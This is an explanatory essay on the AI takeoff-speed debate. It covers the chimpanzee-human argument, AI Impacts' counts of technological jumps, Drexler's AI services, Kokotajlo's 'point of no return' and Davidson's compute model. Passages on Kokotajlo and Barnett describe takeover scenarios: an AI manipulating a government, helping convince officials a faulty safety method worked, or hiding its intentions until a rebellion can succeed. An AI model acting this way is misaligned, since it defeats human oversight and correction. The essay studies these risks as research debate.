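Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. He put human brains at only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms. Yet humans are vastly better at technology, science and accumulating culture. A modest increase in size and a few changes in design therefore seem to have produced an enormous gain in power. If AI development follows the same path, the system just before AGI will be like a chimpanzee, with almost no economic value, and adding some computing power and a little tuning will then produce a system that can dominate the world.

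AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says more carefully that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans suggests a discontinuity in the returns to intelligence, though perhaps not in intelligence itself. Chimpanzees might be fairly close to humans in general cognitive ability and still get almost none of the benefits.

Christiano replied that natural selection favoured chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, not for being useful, and that this had little to do with inventing things. Selection also works on immediate advantages, so it doesn't prepare a species for science that might help its distant descendants. Groups of humans can easily outcompete groups of chimpanzees, but he regarded this as almost a fluke, a side effect of abilities that benefited individuals.

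Quantities that nobody optimizes can change very quickly. For example, a racing car's ability to tow a caravan might differ hugely from one model to the next because no racing team designs for it, while lap times improve by small amounts. AI developers, unlike natural selection, will try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expected the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to look nothing like an actual chimpanzee, and to be almost certainly powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018.

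He also put this in terms of probability. Let p be the probability that selection for other things would produce a leap like the human one if progress in intelligence is smooth. Observing the human leap can then multiply the odds that intelligence involves jumps by at most 1/p. Someone who starts at 20% and sets p at 50% should move to at most 33%. If p is 10%, the limit is 71%. The dispute therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's explanation would have seemed to someone who had never heard of humans, which is hard to judge in hindsight.

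One reader said this reply did the most to move them towards a continuous takeoff, because they hadn't noticed how little chimpanzees were selected for general intelligence. Another called the point new and wanted to think it over. Yudkowsky was not persuaded. In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which collects his first reactions to related work by Grace, he wrote that he could not see why a lack of selection for scientific ability was an answer to how quickly hominids had improved. He could imagine a detailed argument along those lines, but wanted someone to state it.

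Another reader tried to avoid the problem by comparing humans with each other. John von Neumann's brain was about the same size as an average person's, but he was far better at making technology. Christiano answered that his reply still applied, though less strongly, since selection in humans was closer to favouring technological ability. He then made a rough estimate from running. In one half-marathon, finishing times had a standard deviation of more than 10%, so a person four standard deviations above average might be about 50% faster. Successive 50% improvements in the land speed record had taken around eight years each. If information technology improves ten times as fast, going from an average person to von Neumann might take less than a year. Christiano did not take the analogy very seriously but admitted that it seemed to undermine his point. The reading group also thought variation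 among humans was a stronger argument than the comparison with chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky replied in full in September 2021, in a discussion published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He said chimpanzees are nearly useless because they are not general. Building a nuclear power plant requires mastering many fields our ancestors never encountered, so selection could never have prepared an animal for each one separately. Humans can do it because the abilities that helped their ancestors chip handaxes, carry water and outwit one another also worked for chemistry and metallurgy.

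Yudkowsky argued that the gap between humans and chimpanzees reveals something about minds in general, whatever selection happened to favour. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them separate the two species. If so many new fields became accessible to humans at once, he reasoned, some small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open them all up, and AI researchers might find a similar change. He accepted that the differences between selection and engineering could lead to a different path, but he did not think that pointing them out made smooth progress the default. In his view, Christiano was assuming a particular relationship between technology and its effects that the one known example of general intelligence did not follow.

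Yudkowsky is right that the human example still stands after Christiano's reply. The example shows that a design exists in which small changes have very broad effects, but it is much weaker evidence about what AI developers will build before they find such a design. Yudkowsky observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and MuZero were less intelligent than a chimpanzee but better at a wide range of tasks, because they learned shallow patterns from very large amounts of data. He agreed that this kind of training was somewhat closer to the gradual path than evolution had been. A system can therefore become broadly useful without passing through a chimpanzee-like stage, and the remaining question is how useful it becomes before someone builds a more deeply general one.

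*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* points out a weakness in Christiano's explanation. His account seems to imply that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. The post defines a simple change as one that moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce in, say, 100,000 years. But such culture would presumably have been useful to many species, so it is strange that selection hadn't already produced it. If no simple change was available, chimpanzees lacked something harder to acquire, and the human leap would be better evidence of a threshold. Perhaps an animal gains little from being a good learner when its companions have nothing to teach. The pressure to learn from others would then appear only after culture had begun to accumulate, which supports Christiano's idea of a change in what selection favoured.

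Richard Ngo examined the same reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He described the arguments as quite speculative and shifted his view only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, rejects the analogy for a different reason. He argues that the gap in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which cannot happen again, and he points to symbolic language and cumulative culture. This resembles Hanson's older explanation and is open to Yudkowsky's 2013 reply about better ways of sharing knowledge. But it makes the usual comparison, that AI will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, much less secure, because an AI trained on human writing starts out with the accumulated culture that chimpanzees lacked.

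### Where MIRI placed the disagreement

In the 2018 comments, Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to identify where the two sides disagreed. He thought Bostrom's start and end points for takeoff, human-level intelligence and superintelligence, were poor markers of that disagreement. He often summarised MIRI's position as the claim that AGI would destroy or save the world within five years of its development. On this description, MIRI and Christiano could agree on the number of years and still disagree about takeoff.

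According to Bensinger, they differed mainly over whether a "proto-AGI" that was nearly as good in every strategically relevant ability would come before AGI. He thought MIRI had a different kind of disagreement with Hanson, about whether AGI would be a distinct piece of software that somebody invented at a particular time and place.

In the 2019 discussion, Bensinger gave two further reasons for the difference. First, some people at MIRI, including Soares, suspected that there might already be enough hardware for AGI and that only the right software was missing. A working design could then improve a great deal as soon as its developers ran it on more computers. Second, MIRI's researchers tended to think AGI would depend on new insights. Bensinger illustrated this with what he called an unfair caricature, in which two people argue about the power of a nuclear bomb before anyone understands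 nuclear physics. One thinks of it as improved TNT and the other as a small Sun, so they expect very different improvements over existing explosives.

Bensinger was explaining how the views differed, not arguing that MIRI's was correct. Both of his reasons favour a jump only if current AI methods are missing something important. If developers could reach AGI by enlarging and refining systems they already sold, they would have used much of the available hardware along the way. He said MIRI had not written a thorough response because it had other priorities, and he did not want other researchers to wait for one.

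## Whether technology advances in jumps, 2015 to 2020

Christiano had appealed to the history of technology without counting cases. The research group AI Impacts had started counting them in 2015, looking for inventions that had put a technology far ahead of its earlier trend. Its researchers wanted to find out how often such jumps happen and whether to expect one in AI.

### Measuring a jump in years

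In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept updating until 2020, the researchers choose a measure, such as the longest bridge span, and fit a straight line or an exponential curve to its earlier records. They then calculate:

size of jump = years of progress at the old rate − years since the last record

If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

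Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a jump. An explosive's power can be measured by how many kilograms of TNT match one kilogram of it. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that this number rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500. The earlier rise was two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, which is some 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates around 7,000 years, and other ways of fitting the trend also give more than 3,000.

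The same bombs look unremarkable in explosive energy per dollar. Each cost about $335 million to make, in 2014 prices, and yielded the equivalent of 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to $16,800 per ton. TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, also in 2014 prices. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb. It also ignores delivery, since one aircraft could carry a nuclear weapon while 20,000 tons of TNT would have filled some two thousand heavy bombers. But it matters for Christiano's argument, which relied on investors looking for profit and so predicts smooth progress in value for money much more strongly than in energy per kilogram.

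AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump more to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy than to the threshold at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Timing also mattered, because nobody could have invested gradually in the bomb before knowing it was possible. The United States tried to build it almost as soon as it realised that this was feasible, which suggests, as AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out, that the bomb was already worth paying for when physicists discovered the possibility.

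### What the trends contained

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years' progress at the earlier rate, and fifteen contained one equal to a hundred or more. But many of these jumps came from sparse or noisy records. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all of these jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

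These shares overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs (AI Impacts 2019). About fifty remained unexamined or unfinished. The 32% is therefore a loose upper bound for technology in general, although the researchers didn't cover the whole history of every trend and may have missed some jumps. On average, a trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

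The results also depend on the curve. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against an exponential trend, this was a jump of around 400 years. But warships had been growing along a steeper curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. (The ship lost money for years and ended up laying telegraph cables.)

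The most useful cases for the takeoff dispute are those in which steady improvement in the underlying technology produced a sudden jump in results. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners a few years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Speed and range both kept improving, and when a plane first crossed the Atlantic without stopping in 1919, it went about four times as fast as the best liner. Long-range missiles produced a similar jump in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel at thousands of knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so had to break the speed record by a huge margin. These cases are good evidence that smooth improvement can have abrupt effects. They are also evidence that people can sometimes predict those effects, since anyone comparing the speeds of rockets and planes could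 have predicted the missile's jump.

A large jump in technology can be limited to a narrow range of uses. In 1858, the first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross. Ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Jumps were most common in features that were not the main purpose of a product, such as a ship's size. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, and the other 22 had 0.7. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people try hardest, but only indirectly, because Grace had not yet tested whether more effort makes a trend smoother.

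Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace described the pattern as a quick observation that still needed checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

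Only two of the trends, chess and error rates in image recognition, concerned AI, and Go was not in the sample. Progress in chess had been smooth. Image recognition showed no ten-year jump either, though its data covered just two earlier years.

Kokotajlo separately checked whether world output had ever doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore have precedents, but they rest on very uncertain estimates of prehistoric output.

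### Eleven arguments for a jump at AGI

In February 2018, the same month as Christiano's essay, AI Impacts published a review of the reasons to think AGI would be an exception.

| Argument for a jump | Main reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans far outdid other hominids after a short period of evolution | Evolution wasn't selecting for what humans excel at | Weak so far |
| Somewhat larger brains bring much more ability, so more hardware might too | Developers would already be using a great deal of hardware | Weak so far |
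| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate | Unconvincing without a strong reason or a quantitative model |
| Intelligence depends on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
| The owner of one AGI can quickly run a huge number of copies | The copies replace many copies of slightly worse software | Rests on a confusion |
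| Finding an AGI design takes far more computing power than training or running one | As above | Weak, though a stronger version may exist |
| A new kind of technology may start at a high level | Anything important would also improve older, broader measures | Unlikely |
| AlphaZero was itself a jump | One case says little about the rest of AI | Left open |
| An AI that matches people at their best skills will far exceed them at others | People can use partial tools before full replacement | Answered, barring new evidence |
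| Smooth technical progress may cross a threshold in value | Developers spend more in advance to reach a valuable threshold | Weak |
| Overtaking humans is itself a threshold | Human skill varies between people and tasks | Weak |

AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing but called the matter an open question. It answered several of them in the same way, saying that if the feature in question caused jumps, other technologies with that feature would have jumped too, and jumps are rare. In 2018 its researchers had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, but they later counted more, which weakens these replies.

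The reply about thresholds in value has a different problem. AI Impacts imagines that a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to pay almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump while value for money hardly changed. This argument works if manufacturers know about the threshold, but the history of nuclear weapons suggests that they may not.

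If each trend has one large jump per thousand years, the chance of one in a particular trend in a particular decade is about 1%. Evidence about AI that is twenty times as likely if a jump is coming than if it isn't would raise that chance to about 17%. A low base rate means that evidence for a jump has to be strong, but it doesn't help in judging the quality of that evidence. In 1939, a physicist who understood fission would have been right to ignore a thousand years of data on gunpowder. Nobody arguing about AGI in 2018 had a theory as reliable as nuclear physics, so the historical data deserved more weight in that dispute.

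A jump measured in years can also be a small or a large gain, depending on how fast the technology was already improving. When explosives doubled in power every 500 years, a hundred-year jump would have made them only 15% more powerful. If the ability of AI systems doubled every year, a three-year jump would be an eightfold gain, yet AI Impacts wouldn't have counted it even as a moderate discontinuity. A project might therefore gain a commanding lead without any jump of the kind these studies looked for. None of the 38 trends involved a technology that took over the research improving it.

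### Hanson's tests of lumpiness

Hanson asked a related question about the "lumpiness" of research, meaning how much of its progress comes from a few large innovations instead of many small ones. He compared AlphaGo Zero to one large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. He thought two large AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he agreed that AlphaGo was a lump but thought it was in line with the previous seventy years of computing.

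Lumpiness affects how much warning people get. If AGI needed a single discovery, and such discoveries took two centuries on average, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of arriving in any given year, including the next one. If it needed a hundred independent steps of about two years each, the total would typically be within 20 years of 200. Hanson concluded that an early surprise was unlikely. His conclusion holds only if many steps remain, and his evidence for that was experienced researchers' impression that AGI was far off.

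In 2018 Hanson proposed using citation counts to test how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in big steps. His method scores each paper by dividing its citation count by the average for its field and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 scores 5, and so does one with 500 in a field that averages 100. These scores have nearly the same distribution in most fields. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning were advancing in unusually big steps, a few of its papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. He expected that machine learning citations were not unusually concentrated in this way.

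Hanson was right to name an observation that could count against him, but citations are a doubtful measure of progress. Companies may keep their most valuable advances secret, and in very large fields the best-known papers tend to attract ever more citations whatever their merit. Hanson noticed that citations might also depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its contribution. Every field would then show the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely and suggested looking at the value of patents as well.

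Even a perfect measure might miss a threshold. The wiki page *Lumpiness* raises the possibility that small insights make little difference until the last one completes a working system, which is close to Yudkowsky's example of 19 insights out of 20. Early improvements in work on the atomic bomb, for example, produced no explosion until there were enough of them. The page also questions whether a fast takeoff would need more than ordinary lumpiness. Both are fair objections to using citations as evidence against a threshold. Hanson's evidence is stronger against the idea that one team would make all the necessary discoveries alone.

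### Drexler's AI services

Hanson expected many contributors, which raises the question of what AGI would look like if nobody built a single general system. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the most developed answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought earlier writers were wrong to picture advanced AI as a mind with goals. He started instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform.

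Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, told a workshop that January that research and development is a set of tasks. Developers can automate these one at a time. One service might prepare data, while another proposes designs and a third tests them. Each service makes it quicker to build others, so technology improves recursively without any system rewriting its own code. The collection as a whole has general ability, because when no existing service can do a task, the development services build one that can. Shah (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, summarises the result as an intelligence explosion that could surpass human abilities before any single general agent exists.

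Drexler therefore agreed with Yudkowsky about recursive improvement and with Hanson about who would do it. His model implies little about speed. Piecemeal automation might take decades, or it might accelerate sharply once the services cover most of the research.

Hanson welcomed the idea of AI as many separate services. *How Lumpy AI Services?* compares the fear of one dominant AI with Marx's prediction that monopolists would take over each industry and then merge until a few firms ran everything. Economies have kept many firms, and Hanson expected AI to stay divided too. The comparison gives his view some support, but competition law is partly why monopolies haven't spread further, and it may not restrain AI in the same way.

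Others doubted that the services would stay separate. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, is sceptical of many of his conclusions. Its main objection to his model is that one general agent may outcompete a collection of services. What a system learns from one task often helps it with another, as in AlphaGo Zero's merged network. Separate services also have to pass information to one another and may lose some of it. And customers might prefer an agent that can be told to "earn money" and work out the rest over services that somebody still has to direct.

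The reply is that the model has room for agents. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes Drexler's description of them as one class of product rather than a "necessary engine of progress". Developers would build agents with the same automated research that produces everything else, so an agent would face rivals that already had very capable services. This is a good answer to the fear that one agent would suddenly overpower a defenceless world. But agents could still gradually replace the services because customers preferred them, and the safety of having many bounded systems would then disappear without any jump.

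Neither side of this argument had anticipated that developers would combine the two designs by training one large, general model at great expense and then adapting it to thousands of tasks. Drexler's report didn't discuss such models. He acknowledged in 2023 that language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected, though he thought his abstract model still fitted well. His abstract model does fit the way companies sell AI, as a wide range of services, but it fits less well with how they build it, because most of the ability comes from a shared model that only a few companies can afford to train.

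## What takeoff speed should be measured by, 2019 to 2023

Christiano's test of takeoff speed uses only world output. Takeoff counts as slow if output doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a one-year period, whether AI arrives as one general model or as thousands of separate services. Anyone can apply the test to published statistics, which helped make it popular. Between 2019 and 2023, several people argued that it measures the wrong thing and that even a slow takeoff might be less safe than it sounds.

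### Losing control before output accelerates

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argued that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day a company deploys a dangerous system, or a long period years earlier in which people gradually lose influence over events.

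Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, each after some delay. Suppose AI that can speed up the whole economy appears in 2030 and takes five years to spread, so output accelerates in 2035. AI that can manipulate a government might appear in 2032 but need only one year to do it. People would lose control in 2033, while growth still looked normal. Kokotajlo thought anyone who expects the two dates to coincide has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar.

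He gave several reasons why people might lose control to AI before it accelerated the economy. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than human workers to transform the economy, but a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to direct a political faction. Accelerating the economy also requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take longer than seizing power; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anything if its developers had used a defective safety method. It would only have to help persuade officials that the method had worked, which many respected people might already believe. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret, so that the technology existed but hardly affected economic output.

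These scenarios make the order of events uncertain, but they don't make it probable that people would lose control before growth rose, because someone could write an equally long list of ways for AI to raise growth while people still had time to react. Kokotajlo initially called an early point of no return "reasonably likely", but called it probable in a later review of his essay.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this, but world output did not accelerate noticeably until well into the Industrial Revolution. Christiano answered that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by then. The world's population had grown by about 0.08% a year in the two millennia before 1000, while Britain's grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39%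 between 1500 and 1700. He thought the modern equivalent would be American output doubling in 15 years and then in 7, with strange events during the second doubling, which would not have surprised him. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the leading countries was a better measure than world output, and that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought.

Christiano also rejected the main argument. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return. His reason was that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so they could speed up the economy before substantially better AI products existed. This is plausible for software, which a company can update overnight, but less so for construction or medicine, where permits and trials take years however good the software is.

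Kokotajlo wanted to define takeoff speed by conditions before the first potential point of no return. In his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that small failures give warning of large ones, AI systems differ from one another, many people are alarmed, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has already become strange. He described a case in which all of this happens but companies need years to deploy what they invent, so growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. In the opposite case, a government suddenly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. This would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because output doubles in four years before it doubles in one.

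His conditions are closer to what people care about, but they have no scale. Two observers could easily disagree about whether the world was "strange" yet, so nobody could use his definition to settle a bet. He still preferred a relevant definition that needed work to a precise but irrelevant one.

### Prices, adoption and the sectors AI leaves alone

Output can also be a poor guide to how advanced the technology is. Matthew Barnett, who had defended continuous takeoff, pointed out in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay that technologies such as steam engines and computers required costly restructuring. They may even have lowered productivity at first.

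Measured output can also rise only slightly when AI greatly improves one sector. Suppose people spend $50 on software and $50 on housing and always want the two in the same proportion. If AI makes software ten times cheaper, the old basket costs $5 + $50 = $55, so $100 buys 1.82 baskets. If software instead becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs $50.005 and $100 buys 2.00 baskets. The additional thousandfold improvement in software raises measured output by only 10%, because housing now accounts for nearly the whole cost.

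The result changes if people buy more software when it gets cheaper. If they still spend $50 on each good, they buy 10 or 10,000 times as much software and the same amount of housing. Growth then depends on which prices statisticians use to add the two together.

| Prices used | Output if software is 10 times cheaper | Output if software is 10,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 5.5-fold | 5,000-fold |
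| A chained average of old and new | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |
| New prices | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |

The United States has used chained prices since 1996, so its official figures could show a very large jump in this case. But if people spend a smaller share of their income on software as it gets cheaper, the figures would be closer to those in the first example. World output therefore reflects both AI's progress and people's demand for what AI produces.

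AI can also advance steadily while its share of the economy is still too small to affect the total, as in the earlier example of AI output that grows fivefold each year. In what appears to be his reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano said the test's result depends on how one values AI research relative to other mental work. If an hour of thinking counts the same in every field, takeoff might be fast. He thought a fast result fairly unlikely if imaginary "alien accountants" valued all activity by its future benefits, because they would count the value of AI research long before it produced ordinary goods. That is a reasonable interpretation of his original idea, but no statistical office measures output this way, so the test loses its main advantage.

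The same reply in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* suggests a more practical indicator, the revenue general AI systems earn before they transform the world. He guessed that this revenue was in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold each year. Revenue that triples every year grows from $100 billion to $10 trillion in just over four years. The question is whether AI systems would still be too weak to transform the world during those four years.

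### Smooth progress, unequal rivals

Many people assumed that if progress was gradual, no one would gain overwhelming power and mistakes would be correctable. Barnett challenged the first assumption in 2019. He pointed out that continuous progress can still be rapid. Through a series of small improvements, image generators went from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones in late 2018. Continuous progress can also produce great inequality. Rifles improved a little each decade, yet countries that could manufacture them gained a large advantage over those that couldn't.

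Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate how large a lead would give a project that advantage. He started from Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier, partly because one ship of a new type could beat a fleet of the old type. A lead of three years should then be enough at 10 times the speed, and about four months at 100 times. He gave at least a 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to take over, even in a gradual takeoff. One objection was that an industrial country sent back 30 years would lose the suppliers and trade that its army needed, so he may have overestimated how easily it would win.

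A one-year lead gains value as growth speeds up, as in Bostrom's argument about the gap between projects. If one unit is a year of progress at today's pace, and the pace doubles each year, the leader advances by 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units. A rival that follows the same path one year behind trails by one unit after the first year and by eight units after the fourth.

This works only if the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. If both projects share everything they discover after the start, the gap stays at one unit, which the rival could cover in about six and a half weeks at a pace of eight units a year. If the leader instead keeps 10% of its new discoveries secret and the rival keeps none, the leader withholds 1.5 of the 15 units it advances in four years, and the gap grows to 2.5 units. The rival could cover that in less than four months at the same pace, so the lead has shrunk in time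 even though it has grown in discoveries.

When Kokotajlo retracted part of the argument, he explained that he had overlooked this difference. He had assumed that a project could keep a lead of a year or so throughout the takeoff as long as spies and leaks became only slightly more effective. But if most progress is public, a lead in time shrinks automatically as everyone speeds up. He still thought a takeover was possible if a single company did perhaps 30% of the important research at the beginning. The original essay also contains a smaller error. It gives the value of a six-month lead as 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed it would be 5 to 50 years.

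Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as growth accelerated. He doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over a government by lobbying it instead of fighting it. That is a real possibility in a gradual takeoff, but it depends at least as much on political skill as on the size of the technical lead.

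Whether people could correct mistakes is harder to judge. Barnett thought that in a continuous takeoff each system would be only slightly stronger than the ones monitoring it, so people could shut down systems that misbehaved. He expected a failure to look more like a bad product launch than a conquest. A commenter objected that a system too weak to win would have no reason to rebel, and could cooperate until many others shared its aims. Another added that companies would profit from deploying such systems as long as the systems mostly followed instructions, so each company would add a little to a danger that nobody measured.

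Barnett answered that failed rebellions would come before successful ones and that people would learn from them. He said that a system able to hide its intentions indefinitely would already have succeeded in rebelling. He thereby conceded most of the objection, because people can't learn from failures they never see. Continuity gives people more chances to discover problems, but they still need a way to detect them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall but isn't unambiguously safer.

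### From 20% of tasks to 100%

In January 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy proposed measuring takeoff by what AI can do, separately from its effect on the economy. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily perform all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value, and by "readily" he meant that a company could automate the task profitably after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

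Davidson gave the following probabilities, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He warned that they were still changing and that new evidence could shift them substantially.

| Takeoff shorter than | All cognitive tasks | Tasks in AI research only | All cognitive tasks, if AGI is easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
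| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The figures for AI research are lower because he expected AI to automate this work earlier than the rest of the economy, so the measured period starts sooner. The last column shows the results if training an AGI takes about 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms, instead of his central guess of 10^36.

His model estimates the length of takeoff from how much effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, must increase for AI to go from performing 20% of tasks to 100%, and how fast it grows. His best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times more. He thought that the effective computing power of the largest training runs would probably grow more than fivefold each year during this period, and possibly a hundredfold. Takeoff would last 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold. Growth is continuous in both cases, and Scott Alexander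 compares this on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

The gap in training computation between AI that can do 20% of human tasks and AI that can do all of them is very uncertain. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson calculated that a model three times larger would need about ten times as much training computation. If chimpanzees could never do 20% of human tasks, the gap might be only tenfold. But AI has unusual strengths, including a huge memory and constant attention, which could let it do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson noted that people may have automated more than 80% of the mental work done in 1700 without coming close to automating all of it.

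The speed depends on how much faster research goes when AI does part of it. Davidson used a standard economic formula for this, and a simplified version shows why bottlenecks matter. Let A be the amount of work that AI does on half of the tasks in a research project, and H the work that people do on the other half:

output = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson set ρ, which measures how easily one kind of work substitutes for another, at −0.5. Suppose AI does half of the tasks, and AI and human work both start at 1. If AI work grows without limit, output rises at most fourfold, because the human half holds it back. If AI does 90% of the tasks, the limit is a hundredfold. With ρ at −0.1, AI doing only half of the tasks could raise output about a thousandfold. The speed of the last stage of takeoff therefore depends heavily on ρ, which economists have estimated from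 factories and offices that never had millions of artificial researchers added to them.

Alexander found that the intelligence explosion in Davidson's model disappears if bottlenecks are severe enough or if research can't be divided among many workers. This seemed to him to require parameter values that don't match what economists observe. The model also leaves out most kinds of sudden breakthrough, including the new insights that MIRI's researchers expected. Such a breakthrough could make the model's computing-power estimates irrelevant. Davidson put the probability of a jump of more than ten years' progress around the human level at about 6%.

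Davidson's measure answers part of Kokotajlo's complaint by keeping adoption out of the definition. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but he thought that deploying aligned AI in more than 95% of tasks could take about ten. He also gave a 15% chance to a scenario close to the one that worried Kokotajlo, in which AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy before it became able to disempower humanity. With world output at about $100 trillion and half of it paid to workers, $3 trillion corresponds to roughly 6% of tasks. He did not put the chance higher because companies would train AI to be economically useful, not to seize power, and because he expected AI to be capable of well over 60% of tasks before it could take over.

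The measure's main weakness is that nobody can look up its value. In early 2023 Davidson inferred from AI's small revenues that it could not readily automate even 1% of tasks. Alexander, writing later, did not rule out that it could already do 20% of jobs. If informed people can disagree this much about whether takeoff has started, they will also disagree about how long it took.

Davidson's model is another reason to think the word "slow" is misleading. If the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, a longer takeoff means AI starts helping with research earlier, so AGI arrives sooner. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* makes the same point about smooth progress in general.

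### The doubling test in 2026

At its current rate, world output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. The International Monetary Fund estimates that it grew by a little over 3% a year in 2024 and 2025. At 3.3% a year, output rises by 14% in four years and doubles in about 21. The Fund adjusts for local prices, which gives extra weight to poorer, faster-growing countries. At market exchange rates, a doubling takes closer to 25 years. Nobody can rule out that a four-year doubling has just begun, but after a first year at 3%, output would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three.

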